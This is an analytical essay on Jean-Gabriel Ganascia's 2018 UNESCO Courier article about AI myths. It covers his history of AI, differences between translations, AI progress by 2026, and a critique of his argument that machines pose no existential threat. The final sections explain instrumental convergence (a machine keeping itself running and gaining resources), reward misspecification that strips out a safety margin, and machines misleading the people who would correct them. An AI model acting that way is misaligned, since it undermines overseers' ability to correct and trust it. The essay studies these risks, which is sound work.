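# Jean-Gabriel Ganascia's "Artificial intelligence: between myth and reality" (UNESCO Courier, 2018)

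## What is the article, and what does it argue?

"Artificial intelligence: between myth and reality" is a three-page article for general readers by the French computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia. It appeared in *Artificial Intelligence*, the July–September 2018 issue of The UNESCO Courier, the quarterly magazine of the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. Ganascia argues that artificial intelligence (AI) is a scientific discipline with an uneven sixty-year history, that the idea of an artificial mind competing with people comes from science fiction, and that machines do not threaten humanity's existence.

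Ganascia studied engineering and philosophy, and he says in La Réserve Magazine's interview *Is our human authenticity under threat from artificial intelligence?* that using machines to analyse thought let him combine the two. He defended a dissertation on knowledge-based systems in 1983 and another on symbolic learning in 1987, according to Polytechnique Insights' *Jean-Gabriel Ganascia*. Both subjects belong to the older tradition of AI, in which programs work with explicit statements and rules rather than the numerical weights of a neural network. By 2018 he was a professor at Sorbonne University and a researcher at LIP6, its computer science laboratory. He also chaired the ethics committee of the CNRS, France's national research organisation, from 2016 to 2021. An OECD speaker biography credits him with more than 500 papers and a dozen books for the general public.

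One of those books, *Le mythe de la Singularité* ("The myth of the Singularity"), came out a year before the article and covers much of the same material in more detail. The Singularity is a hypothetical point at which self-improving machines overtake humans and change becomes uncontrollable. The usual reasoning is that once machines can design better machines than people can, each generation will design a better one, faster than the last. The word comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving regularly. Leroux and Larivée (2025), in *Les promesses de la singularité technologique*, trace the technological sense back to the mathematician John von Neumann. They also point out that believers in the Singularity agree little on its date. The writer Vernor Vinge first expected it in 2023, while the American futurist Ray Kurzweil named 2045 and later brought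 that forward to 2030.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do the full range of human cognitive tasks, is a more modest idea than the Singularity. AGI could exist without a Singularity, for instance if machines matched people and then improved only slowly. Ganascia treats "Strong AI" as another name for AGI, although philosophers often reserve that term for the claim that a suitably programmed computer would really have a mind. An existential threat is a danger that could end humanity or permanently destroy its prospects, so a technology could do enormous harm without being one.

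Ganascia's 2017 book, *Le mythe de la singularité*, attacks both the belief in the Singularity and the people who promote it. Its summary presents the belief as a new millenarianism, a doctrine that the present order is about to end, and describes Kurzweil and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom as "technogourous". Leroux and Larivée, whose paper builds on the book, borrow its term *pompier pyromane*, a firefighter who starts fires, for entrepreneurs who sound the alarm about AI while investing huge sums in it. They report that Ganascia suggests several possible motives, including hubris, publicity for the companies and political gain. He told La Réserve Magazine that he does not believe in a sudden moment when machines seize power. He does take seriously the political danger that the digital world gives power to forces that, unlike democratic states, do not have to account for their actions.

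Very little of this appears in the Courier article, which never uses the word "Singularity". Ganascia also leaves out the technology companies' motives, the comparison with religious prophecy and the prospect of uploading minds to computers. He mentions Kurzweil, the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk, but not Bostrom, who had written a book making the philosophical case for worry. In three pages Ganascia had to leave some things out, but he names famous people on the other side without giving any of their arguments.

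### The issue it appeared in

The issue, "Artificial Intelligence: The promises and the threats", ran to 72 pages. UNESCO published it in nine languages: Arabic, Chinese, English, Esperanto, French, Portuguese, Russian, Sardinian and Spanish. The UNESCO Courier announced it by email no later than 13 July 2018. Ganascia's article opens the section on AI, before articles on killer robots and schooling and an interview with the machine-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio about the monopolisation of research. The Portuguese edition, O Correio da UNESCO's *Inteligência artificial* (2018), used the phrase from Ganascia's title, "Entre o mito e a realidade", as its cover line.

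The editorial's position is similar to Ganascia's. "As things stand, the AI cannot think", the editors wrote, and they added that nobody is close to downloading a human being into a computer. They were much more worried about applications already in use, such as intrusive data collection, racially prejudiced facial recognition and autonomous weapons. They called an international regulatory instrument "essential", noted that UNESCO was starting work on one, and gave the plan the magazine's support. Ganascia's opening article suited that cause because it moved attention from imaginary dangers to present ones. Under a notice in the magazine's masthead, articles express their authors' opinions and do not commit the organisation, so Ganascia's view is not necessarily UNESCO's.

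### The argument, in order

A short third-person introduction, probably by the editors, appears above the article. It gives Ganascia's answer to the question of whether machines are likely to become smarter than humans as "No".

Ganascia starts with history. AI "officially began" in 1956, at a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in the United States, and its founders probably chose the name for effect. He thinks the name has caused a misunderstanding because people use it in two senses. He accepts the first, in which AI is a discipline that simulates the faculties of intelligence on machines. This discipline rests on the founders' conjecture that every cognitive function can be described precisely enough to be programmed. He rejects the second sense, in which AI is an intelligent artificial being that would compete with humans. He links this idea to old legends such as the golem, the figure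 brought to life in Jewish folklore, and regards AGI as its modern form. He sets it aside ("We will not discuss this second meaning here") because he thinks it owes more to science fiction than to experiment and observation.

What follows is a history of the discipline in six stages:

- early euphoria, with reckless predictions that later brought the researchers heavy criticism
- "dark years" from the mid-1960s
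- a turn to the representation of knowledge, which led to expert systems
- machine learning
- the joining of AI to robotics and human-machine interfaces from the late 1990s
- a "renaissance" since 2010, built on large quantities of data and deep learning

After the history, Ganascia lists applications of AI and takes them seriously. Machines have beaten champions at chess and Go, they help to prove theorems, and they diagnose melanomas from photographs better than dermatologists do. Cars drive themselves and robots fight in wars. He also sees a "major epistemological rupture" across the sciences, as researchers run experiments on computers with massive quantities of data.

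The last part is about ethics. Ganascia writes that machines "are exceeding our cognitive faculties in most fields" and that this leads people to fear three things: that work will become scarce, that individuals will lose freedom and security, and that more "intelligent" machines will replace humanity. He replies that work is changing and requires new skills, but is not disappearing. He also argues that AI does not inevitably undermine freedom, "so long as we remain vigilant" about intrusions into private life. He flatly rejects the third fear, writing that "machines pose no existential threat to humanity".

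Ganascia supports that verdict by distinguishing technical autonomy from moral autonomy. Machines have technical autonomy because a chain of material causes leads from information to a decision without human intervention. They lack moral autonomy because they have no will of their own and serve objectives people give them. He grants that they can still "confuse and mislead us" while carrying out those objectives.

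Ganascia declines to discuss AI as an entity on his first page, but on his third he judges whether it is dangerous, in a single paragraph. The introduction's "No" also fits badly with what he wrote below it. If machines already exceed human faculties in most fields, their lack of intelligence cannot be what makes them safe. His argument for their safety is about will, and it would have to hold for a very capable machine too.

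### The French, English and Portuguese texts

The French version of the article, in Le Courrier de l'UNESCO's *Intelligence artificielle* (2018), has the same structure and examples as the English one, but several claims differ in strength. The Portuguese version matches the English on most of these points.

| Point | French | English | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI belongs to the imagination | no time limit | "at least for now" | "pelo menos por enquanto" (at least for now) |
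| Whom programs beat at Go in 2016 | "l'un des meilleurs joueurs au monde" (one of the world's best players) | "the world's best" players | "os melhores jogadores do mundo" (the world's best players) |
| Routine tasks | "susceptibles d'être automatisées" (open to automation) | "are now automated" | "são agora automatizadas" (are now automated) |
| Elimination of some trades | "éventuellement" (possibly) | "eventually" | "eventualmente" (normally "possibly") |
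| Who fears ethical risks | "certains" (some people) | nobody in particular | nobody in particular |
| The third fear | "dépassement" (overtaking) of humanity | "overtaking" of humanity | "dominação" (domination) of humanity |
| Link between the verdict and its reason | "car" (because) | a new sentence | a new sentence |

The difference between the English and French versions on AGI matters most for anyone judging the article years later. With "at least for now", the English describes the state of research in 2018, so later events could make it outdated without showing that Ganascia was wrong at the time. The French has no such qualifier, but it is in the present tense, so it isn't a prediction that AGI will never exist either.

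The English version makes stronger claims about work than the French. It says that machines have already taken over several routine tasks and that some trades will eventually disappear, while the French says that many routine tasks could now be automated and that some trades may disappear. A mistranslation of *éventuellement*, which means "possibly" but is often mistaken for "eventually", would explain the difference.

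The missing "because" is a smaller matter, but it affects how the verdict reads. In French, the verdict is one long sentence, in which machines are in no way an existential risk *because* their autonomy is only technical. In English, the denial stands alone and the remarks on autonomy follow it, so a hurried reader could miss what is plain in the French, that the denial rests entirely on the argument about autonomy.

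It is unclear from the magazine whether the French or English text came first. The mastheads of both The UNESCO Courier and Le Courrier de l'UNESCO list translators without matching them to articles. The summary of Ganascia's book *Intelligence artificielle* has phrases almost identical to the French article's passage on applications, including the automata that recognise "la parole articulée" (articulate speech). Ganascia therefore had his own French wording to draw on, which is some evidence of a French draft, but he could also have reworked the text in either language or approved the English changes.

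The source of the Portuguese translation is easier to identify. The English describes AI as transforming many "trades", which O Correio da UNESCO translates as "transações" (transactions). That mistake makes sense only if the translators were looking at the English word, because the French *métiers* cannot mean transactions. They must also have had another source, because their caption to a photograph of ENIAC, an early electronic computer, mentions its use for ballistic calculations and its retirement in 1955. Both details are in the French caption but not the English one. The Portuguese keeps Ganascia's conclusion that machines lack moral autonomy but distorts his reasoning. He writes that they lack it "even if" they mislead us, whereas in the Portuguese they lack it because "even they" confuse and deceive us.

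### Republication and citation

A few other outlets reprinted or listed the article. *Artificial intelligence*, from the Kazakh news agency Kazinform, reprints the English text up to the end of the six stages and refers readers elsewhere for the rest. It therefore includes the history and the dismissal of AGI, but not the applications, the ethical risks or the verdict. Modern Diplomacy also carried the article, and the website's author page, *Jean-Gabriel Ganascia*, lists no other piece by him. *Artificial Intelligence Special Report* (2019), a notice from ICHEI, a UNESCO-affiliated centre for higher education in China, puts the article first among the issue's highlights, although the list follows the order of the contents page. The University of São Paulo's site for course materials has a copy of the Portuguese issue, so some students there have probably had it as reading.

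The book's reception is better documented than the article's. It won the Roberval prize and has been translated into Japanese, Portuguese, Korean and Arabic, according to the profile *Jean-Gabriel Ganascia* by SCAI, Sorbonne University's AI centre. Leroux and Larivée used the book as their starting point when they discussed Ganascia's case against the Singularity in a scholarly journal in 2025.

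## What does it say AI is and can do, and has that held up?

### A discipline and a rival

Ganascia's argument depends on distinguishing AI as a discipline, the science of simulating intelligence on machines, from AI as an entity, an artificial rival to people. In the first sense, a chess program is a product of AI roughly as a vaccine is a product of medicine, and it makes no sense to ask whether AI is cleverer than people, because AI is a field of study.

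Ganascia defines AI broadly. He writes that the Dartmouth researchers wanted to simulate the intelligence of animals, plants, societies and evolving species as well as humans, so a program can count as AI without resembling a human mind.

Ganascia describes AI as a discipline based on the Dartmouth conjecture that every cognitive function can be described precisely enough to be programmed. He includes learning, reasoning, perception, scientific discovery and artistic creativity among these functions. He judges that sixty years of work had neither disproved the conjecture nor irrefutably proved it. That was reasonable, partly for logical reasons. The conjecture covers *all* cognitive functions, so any number of successful programs would support it without proving it. Refuting it would require showing that some function cannot be described precisely enough to program, which is much harder than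 showing that nobody has done so yet.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus tried something close to that in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a paper for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. He argued that people rely on three ways of handling information that programs for digital computers leave out: a background awareness of what matters, a sense of what is essential and what is accidental, and a tolerance of ambiguity. He concluded that activities that need them would have to wait for an entirely different kind of computer, and that the brain was its only existing prototype. Ganascia doesn't mention Dreyfus, although he borrows one of Dreyfus's best stories, as we will see.

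The conjecture also makes the two meanings of AI harder to separate than Ganascia suggests. If people can program every cognitive function, including discovery and creativity, they could in principle combine the programs in one machine, which would be an AGI. It might not be anyone's rival, but it would have the abilities that Ganascia assigns to science fiction. He can consistently hold that the conjecture was open and that AGI was nowhere in sight in 2018, but AGI is still part of the subject he calls "open and full of potential".

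### From the prophets to deep learning

Ganascia calls his first stage "the time of the prophets". The programs of the 1950s worked mostly by search. A chess or logic program tries sequences of steps. The number of possible sequences grows far too quickly for it to try them all, so it uses heuristics, which are rules of thumb for picking the promising ones. The early results were impressive. Dreyfus records that the Logic Theorist, a program by Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon, proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a founding work of modern logic.

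Ganascia's example of reckless prediction is Simon's 1958 claim that a machine would be world chess champion within ten years unless the rules barred it. He has the wording right and the date nearly right. Simon made the forecast on 14 November 1957, at a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh, in a talk written with Newell and published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). The talk included three other ten-year forecasts, and Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints all four. The other three were that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem, that a computer would write music critics valued, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of programs or qualitative statements. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, forty years after the forecast.

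Ganascia's details are less reliable when he turns to the "dark years". He writes that a ten-year-old child beat a computer at chess in 1965. Dreyfus tells what is almost certainly the same story, but he dates the game to October 1960, when a ten-year-old novice beat the Newell, Shaw and Simon program in 35 moves. Dreyfus's paper came out in December 1965, so Ganascia or an intermediate source probably mistook the year of the paper for the year of the game. The child won less than three years after Simon's forecast, during the supposed euphoria, so the game is poor evidence of a slowdown in the mid-1960s. Better evidence is Dreyfus's report that chess programs hardly improved in the five years after the game.

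Dreyfus also accused Simon and his colleagues of keeping quiet about their failures. The computer scientist Seymour Papert drafted a long reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, which addressed the charge in a chapter headed "Liars?". Ganascia mentions the "heavy criticism" in half a sentence, but it was a bitter quarrel in which AI researchers contested the criticism.

Ganascia's other piece of evidence for the dark years is *Language and Machines*, a 1966 report on machine translation, which he wrongly says the US Senate commissioned. According to its preface, the director of the National Science Foundation requested the inquiry on behalf of his own agency, the Department of Defense and the CIA, which had all been funding translation research. The National Academy of Sciences then set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to carry it out. The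 French edition, *Le Courrier de l'UNESCO*, also names the Senate, so the error didn't come from translation.

He also writes that the report described the "intrinsic limitations" of machine translation, which overstates the committee's conclusion. ALPAC's objections were mainly practical. In one test it cites, people who read raw machine translations of Russian physics papers were 21 per cent slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29 per cent lower. Correcting the output by hand could cost more than hiring a translator, and the United States had translators to spare. The committee thought a quick breakthrough "very unlikely", but it printed a researcher's view that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible, and it favoured continuing the research for the sake of science. Its chairman recommended spending $2.5 to $3 million a year on computational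 linguistics, partly because reviewers feared the report would lead funders to abandon the whole field. Their fear was reasonable, since most of the funded research on language processing at the time was on full-scale machine translation (Hutchins, 1996).

Ganascia's account of the setback is broadly right despite its errors. But the committee's finding that machine translation was uneconomic did not establish the technology's limits, and machine translation is now an everyday product.

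In the third stage, "semantic AI", researchers turned from general search methods to writing down facts about a subject in a form a program could use, such as a network of concepts joined by relations like "is a kind of". An expert system adds rules collected from specialists ("if the patient has these symptoms, suspect this infection") and a procedure that chains the rules to reach a conclusion. Ganascia mentions the "enormous hopes" these systems raised in the early 1980s but not the disappointment later in the decade, when companies found that the rules were expensive to collect and failed on cases nobody had foreseen.

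Machine learning, the fourth stage, removes much of the need to write rules by hand. The programmer supplies examples and a measure of error, and the program adjusts its own numbers or rules until the error falls. Ganascia describes this as computers that "automatically reprogramme themselves", which is a little misleading, because in most such systems the learning program stays the same and only the numbers it adjusts change. His term "neo-connectionism" refers to the revival of neural networks, in which many simple units pass numbers to one another through weighted connections.

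Ganascia's fifth stage, which began in the late 1990s, joined AI to robots and interfaces. Researchers in affective computing estimate a person's emotions from signs such as the face or voice, and build machines that reproduce those signs. Ganascia writes only that these machines "suggested the presence of feelings". He also places chatbots in this stage, but mentions them only in passing. Most people now encounter AI through chatbots, and the systems behind them come from his sixth stage.

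That stage, the "renaissance" since 2010, is based on deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. Each layer transforms the output of the one before, so a network for images can detect edges first, then shapes, then whole objects. During training, a procedure works backwards from each error to calculate how much each connection contributed to it, then adjusts the connections slightly. Programmers don't specify which features the network should detect. Training takes a great deal of data and computing power, and Ganascia is right that both became available around 2010.

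### Melanomas and robot soldiers

Ganascia wrote in 2018 that machines were already better than dermatologists at diagnosing melanomas from photographs taken with mobile phones. He gave no source, but it was probably a well-known 2017 *Nature* study by Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues, *Dermatologist-level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks*.

Esteva and colleagues took a network that had already learned from about 1.28 million everyday images and retrained it on roughly 129,000 pictures of skin diseases. They then tested it on 130 photographs, 33 of melanomas and the rest of moles, and compared it with 22 dermatologists, who said for each picture whether they would biopsy or treat the lesion or reassure the patient. The study measured sensitivity, the share of cancers caught, and specificity, the share of harmless lesions correctly passed. For most of the dermatologists,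 there was a threshold setting at which the network did better. The researchers wrote that the network outperformed the average of the dermatologists, which gives Ganascia's "better" some support, but their overall conclusion was the more cautious one that it performed on a par with the experts.

The test used pictures from a hospital and curated research archives, not phone photographs, and the team had removed blurry and distant shots. Esteva and colleagues say that phones could one day bring the method to patients, but that it still needed testing in real clinics. Ganascia's article presents phone use as already achieved, in both French and English.

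Later evidence supports the claim about the network better than the claim about phones. Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics*, pooled 11 studies that followed patients forward in time and found AI and dermatologists about equally good. These studies used dermoscopy, in which a doctor examines the skin through a special magnifying instrument, and most of them admitted only patients with suspicious or pigmented lesions, so the result may not carry over to ordinary practice. Phone apps have done worse. The review *Advancements in Diagnosis of Neoplastic and Inflammatory Skin Diseases* (2025) describes a trial of one app on 1,204 pigmented lesions, in which the app labelled 27 times as many lesions high-risk as dermatologists did and had a sensitivity between 41 and 83 per cent. In some studies, apps have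 rated nearly 30 per cent of melanomas as low risk, according to *Imaging in Cutaneous Melanoma* (2026). All of this evidence concerns specialised image classifiers, and the newest general-purpose models might do better, but the claim about phones was wrong in 2018 and later evidence on apps does not support it.

Ganascia writes that robots "are fighting wars instead of humans" and refers readers to an article in the same issue by the Russian arms journalist Vasily Sychev. Sychev describes weapons that can pick out targets and control fire, including Russia's S-400 missiles, America's Aegis system for warships and the sentry robots on South Korea's northern border, but he says the military uses none of them in automatic mode. He warns of a future in which armies of robots fight with nobody in command, and he suspects that armed forces are already tempted by it. Ganascia was right if he meant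 only that a remotely controlled machine can take a soldier's place at the front, but his wording suggests that robots were already fighting on their own, which Sychev says had not yet happened.

In both examples, Ganascia overstated what AI could do, even though his purpose was to dispel myths about it.

### Smarter than humans?

Similarly, but on a larger scale, Ganascia's claim that machines exceed our faculties "in most fields" conflicts with the introduction's "No" to the idea of machines smarter than humans. The French is just as strong (*outrepassent nos facultés cognitives dans la plupart des domaines*), so a careless translation can't explain the conflict.

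The two statements are compatible if "most fields" refers to the discipline, which has produced superhuman programs for one faculty after another, and the "No" refers to a single machine more intelligent than a person. Ganascia's examples are all separate programs: one plays chess, another transcribes speech, and a third picks a face out of millions. Each exceeds people at its own task, but none can do the others' work. This reading also fits his remark that most dimensions of intelligence, "except perhaps humour", can be analysed and reconstructed by computer, and the quotation marks he puts around "intelligent" when he describes the machines that people fear.

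He may also have had consciousness in mind. The interviewer in Visionary Marketing's *AGI (General Artificial Intelligence), Myth or Reality?* (2024) credits Ganascia with clarifying the difference between intelligence and sentience. If being "smarter" requires conscious experience, then no test score would make a machine smarter than a person. But the Courier article contains no such argument, and most readers will take "smarter" to mean better at thinking through problems.

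The first reading is probably the fairest, but even on that reading "most fields" was an exaggeration in 2018, when machines excelled at games, recognition and other well-defined tasks but had nothing like a professional's command of law, history or engineering. The "No" also now depends on the programs staying separate. That described AI well in 2018, but nothing in the Dartmouth conjecture suggested that the programs would remain separate.

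### Where things stand in late 2026

The change is clearest in mathematics, partly because a proof is either right or wrong. Ganascia wrote in 2018 that computers were "proving, or helping to prove" theorems. At the time, that mostly meant checking large numbers of cases or verifying arguments people had already found.

In May 2026 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that an internal OpenAI model had settled a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős in 1946. The problem is to find the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart among n points on a plane. Erdős conjectured that this number grows only barely faster than n, with an exponent that shrinks towards 1 as n increases. The model found arrangements in which the exponent stays above 1 by a fixed amount. That amount is only about 10⁻³⁸, but any fixed amount refutes the conjecture. According to Aaronson (2026),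 in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*, the mathematician Will Sawin soon improved the exponent to about 1.014.

Larger results followed, including OpenAI's AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Aaronson described in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026). The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, it is extremely hard to do even slightly better than the standard approximate methods. One specialist who had spent years on the problem said the proof uses a completely new construction.

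Then, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which limits how far the number of primes can differ from a standard estimate. He published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several checking programs.

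Headline writers disagreed about who deserved the credit. Williams's title credits the mathematician, Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) credits the machine, and The Innovation Insights' *AI-assisted proof of Riemann Hypothesis passes independent verification* (2026) credits both. Alpöge's account, as summarised in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), supports crediting both. He guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might combine, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Ganascia's phrase "proving, or helping to prove" still holds, although both proving and helping now cover far more than he could have had in mind.

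These proofs are strong evidence for part of the Dartmouth conjecture, because scientific discovery is on Ganascia's list of functions and computers can now do some of it at the highest level. But the founders expected to describe each function precisely and then program it, and nobody has written down how a mathematician comes upon an idea. Engineers described a way of learning instead, and the machines gained the ability through training. This partly supports Dreyfus, who criticized the attempt to spell intelligence out in explicit steps. But he was wrong to expect that progress would need an entirely different kind of computer, because today's neural networks run on digital ones.

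Results on ARC-AGI-3 make it harder to argue that Claude is a specialist in proofs as Deep Blue was in chess. This test consists of small interactive environments whose rules the player has to work out, so it measures how well a system copes with something unfamiliar. Deep Blue couldn't have attempted any of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1 per cent. In November, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100 per cent with a test setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3 per cent on the standard one. His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, from the same month, puts Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 79 per cent on the standard setup.

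Ganascia presents the early forecasters as a warning against excitement, and he is right that Simon's dates were wrong. AI has since produced the important new theorem that Simon and Newell predicted, but they expected it by 1967. More recent forecasts have mostly been too cautious. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction) and the public had expected far too little progress. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd himself had predicted that models would reach 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. They reached 94 per cent by September.

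Todd's 18 months and Simon's ten years are not really comparable, and a forecaster can underestimate progress over the next year while overestimating it over the next decade. Still, Simon's failed forecast is weaker evidence against today's optimists than Ganascia's history implies. A 2020 Conversable Economist post made this point, noting that experts may underestimate the difficulties of their field but that overoptimism in 1957 doesn't prove later optimism unfounded. The post also put machines at "a considerable distance" from the range of the human mind, and six years later that judgement looks dated too.

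Ganascia set AGI aside because it had no "tangible scientific reality" confirmed by experiment and observation. That was a fair account of the evidence in 2018, and the English text limits the claim to the time of writing. In 2026 researchers measure how general these systems are and publish the scores. This evidence doesn't establish that AGI exists. The best models still fall short of people on the standard version of ARC-AGI-3, and Alpöge had to steer Claude towards the right setting. A sceptic can still deny that any machine has the full range of human abilities, but would now have to argue from the experiments, the kind of evidence Ganascia asked for.

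## Does it show that machines pose no existential threat?

Ganascia argues that machines pose no existential threat because they lack a will, so an increase in their capabilities doesn't by itself refute him. His argument succeeds only if this conclusion follows from what he says about the will.

### The argument and its missing step

The last paragraph of the article in The UNESCO Courier contains three premises and a conclusion. They connect only if the reader adds a fourth premise, which Ganascia doesn't state:

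1. Machines have only technical autonomy: a chain of material causes leads from information to a decision.
2. They lack moral autonomy, because they have no will of their own.
3. They stay bound to the objectives that people assign to them.
4. (Unstated) Only something with a will of its own could threaten humanity's existence.
5. So machines pose no existential threat to humanity.

Step 4 is necessary because the first three steps are also true of nuclear missiles, and it doesn't follow that missiles are no threat to humanity's existence. A chain of material causes leads from a missile's launch signal to its explosion. The missile has no will, and it serves an objective that somebody gave it.

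Ganascia would presumably agree about missiles, since he, Tessier and Powers (2018) praise Albert Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell in *On the Autonomy and Threat of "Killer Robots"* for confronting "the existential threat of nuclear weapons". If bombs can be an existential threat, step 4 is false as stated.

Ganascia may have meant something narrower. He is answering the fear that more "intelligent" machines will replace humanity, which suggests a revolt that the machines start on their own. A missile can't start a war by itself, and perhaps only a machine with a will could turn against its makers in that sense. This reading makes the argument much better, but the argument then shows only that machines will not rebel. His sentence rules out every existential threat from machines, and rebellion is only one of several ways a machine could be dangerous.

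### What he means by autonomy

Ganascia (2018) explains the distinction between the two kinds of autonomy more fully in *La révolution de l'Intelligence artificielle (IA) en autonomie*, an article in a French defence journal. He points out that "autonomy" comes from the Greek words for "self" and "law". The word first applied to cities that made their own laws. Enlightenment philosophers extended it to people who choose the principles they live by, an ideal that he thinks nobody fully attains.

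A car with autonomy in this strict sense might refuse to drive its owner to the swimming pool because parking there is awkward, or because it had a different goal. Nobody would want such a car, and Ganascia argues that no responsible soldier would want such a weapon either. What engineers call an autonomous car is an automaton, because a person chooses the destination and the car works out how to get there.

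He also gives AI's technical definition of an agent as something with sensors, a set of possible actions, a procedure for deciding among them, and either goals or a reward function, which is a numerical measure of how well it is doing. The agent chooses actions that bring it closer to its goal or raise its expected total reward, but it doesn't choose the goal or the reward function.

This distinction is clear and useful, and it supports the second premise well enough for the machines of 2018. But technical autonomy is already broad on this account. Ganascia notes that engineers increasingly use "autonomous" for machines whose behaviour is both effective and unpredictable. A machine can therefore surprise its makers while doing exactly what it is rewarded for.

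In the French text of the article, published in Le Courrier de l'UNESCO, machines remain *asservies* to our objectives. The word means "enslaved", but engineers also use it for a device that feedback holds to a set value. A thermostat is *asservi* in this sense. If somebody sets it to 40 degrees by mistake, it will heat the room to 40 degrees.

### Danger without a will

The main objection to Ganascia builds on cases like the thermostat. A capable machine can be dangerous without any will of its own if it pursues an objective that leaves out something its makers care about.

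Nick Bostrom developed the theory behind this in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. His orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of this skill could be combined with almost any final goal, so a machine would not acquire humane goals just by becoming more intelligent. His second thesis, instrumental convergence, is that the same intermediate steps are useful for very different final goals. Whether a machine has to make paperclips or prove theorems, it will usually do better if it keeps running, keeps its goal unchanged, improves its abilities and acquires more resources. Despite the paper's title, a machine needs only a goal and the ability to work out what serves it, not a will in Ganascia's sense.

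The computer scientist Stuart Russell made the engineering case in *Human Compatible* (2019). He objects to what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine optimises it. He compares this to King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and found that his food did too. Russell also argues that the danger doesn't depend on whether machines have an inner life. If you analysed a program and found that it would carry out a plan that destroys humanity, being told that it was or wasn't conscious wouldn't change your prediction. Being told whether it had a will wouldn't change it either.

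For example, a machine might have 100 units of effort to divide between output, *x*, and a safety margin, *m*. Its makers care about both, but its score counts only *x*. It gets the highest possible score, 100, by setting *x* = 100 and *m* = 0, although nobody asked it to remove the safety margin. If the makers' real aim were the highest product of *x* and *m*, the best division would be 50 and 50, worth 2,500, and the machine's division would be worth nothing.

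Including the safety margin in the score may not be enough. If the score is *x* + 0.1*m*, every unit moved from safety to output still gains 0.9, so the best split is again 100 and 0. A rule that *m* must be at least 20 would produce 80 and 20, but somebody has to think of it. A weak machine might search badly and stop at 70 and 30, so a more capable one would be worse for its makers. Russell described the general pattern in a 2014 comment for the website Edge: when an objective depends on only some of the variables a system controls, the system will often push the others to extreme values.

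Ganascia and colleagues describe a similar gap in real weapons. The software in existing systems compares radar signals or images with stored signatures of tanks, airbases and missile batteries. It can't assess what is around the target, such as whether civilians are present. Because the specification leaves this out, humans have to supervise the targeting.

None of this proves that AI will end humanity. For a lost safety margin to lead to extinction, a machine would need enormous reach, and people would have to fail to stop it in time. Critics can reasonably dispute both steps, but these are questions about capability and control, which Ganascia's argument doesn't address. He argues from machines' lack of a will, which can't settle whether they pose an existential threat.

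### Material causes, and who "we" are

Ganascia writes that the technical autonomy of machines corresponds "only to material chains of causality" running from information to decision. On most scientific accounts the same is true of people. Light reaches the eye, neurons fire and a hand moves. If those accounts are right, material causes can't show that machines lack a will unless they also show that humans lack one.

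Ganascia says that an agent in the philosophical sense is the origin of its actions, whereas existing machines merely execute instructions that people wrote. That description of machines fits an expert system better than a neural network, whose behaviour depends on numbers that were adjusted in training and that nobody wrote. He also doesn't explain how a human could be the origin of an action if material causes produce human actions too. He could answer that humans aren't wholly material, but he doesn't argue for that, and it would fit awkwardly with his sympathy for the Dartmouth conjecture that machines can reproduce every cognitive function.

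Ganascia would do better to drop the point about causes and keep the one about objectives. People can reflect on their aims and reject them, even if upbringing and biology gave them those aims, and the machines of 2018 could do nothing comparable. This difference is real, but it doesn't make a machine safe.

The word "we" in "the objectives that we have assigned to them" is also a problem. Companies, armies and individuals assign objectives to machines, rather than humanity as a whole, and some of them may want to do harm. Numerama's *L'IA pourrait-elle vraiment provoquer la disparition de l'humanité ?* (2026) includes biological weapons and nuclear war among the ways AI could contribute to a catastrophe, alongside an AI that pursues its goals regardless of human survival. A machine that helped a terrorist design a virus could still be pursuing the objective it was assigned.

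Ganascia recognizes this in other contexts. He and his co-authors ask who would specify an autonomous weapon's algorithms and who should face prosecution when it breaks the laws of war. They also call on scientists to oppose another arms race, "the outcome of which might escape human control". Competing states could each assign objectives that make sense for themselves and still end up with a result none of them chose.

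In his 2024 interview with Visionary Marketing, Ganascia warned people to fear the owners of the technology and named Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as the danger. This suggests another reading of the article, that machines are no threat because moral responsibility always lies with people. That is a defensible claim about blame, but it doesn't rule out an existential threat, because the people responsible could still use machines to endanger human survival.

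### Can people correct or stop the machine?

The best reply on Ganascia's side is that designers test a system after setting its objective, notice when it behaves badly, and then change the objective or turn the machine off. Engineering normally works this way, which explains why most badly specified programs cause annoyance rather than disaster. Ganascia told La Réserve Magazine that people will always keep power over decisions.

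Correction works only if somebody notices the problem in time. In the example of the 100 units, the makers would be pleased to see a record output. Nothing would look wrong until an accident that the missing margin should have absorbed. Machines can also mislead us, as Ganascia concedes, which makes the problem harder to notice.

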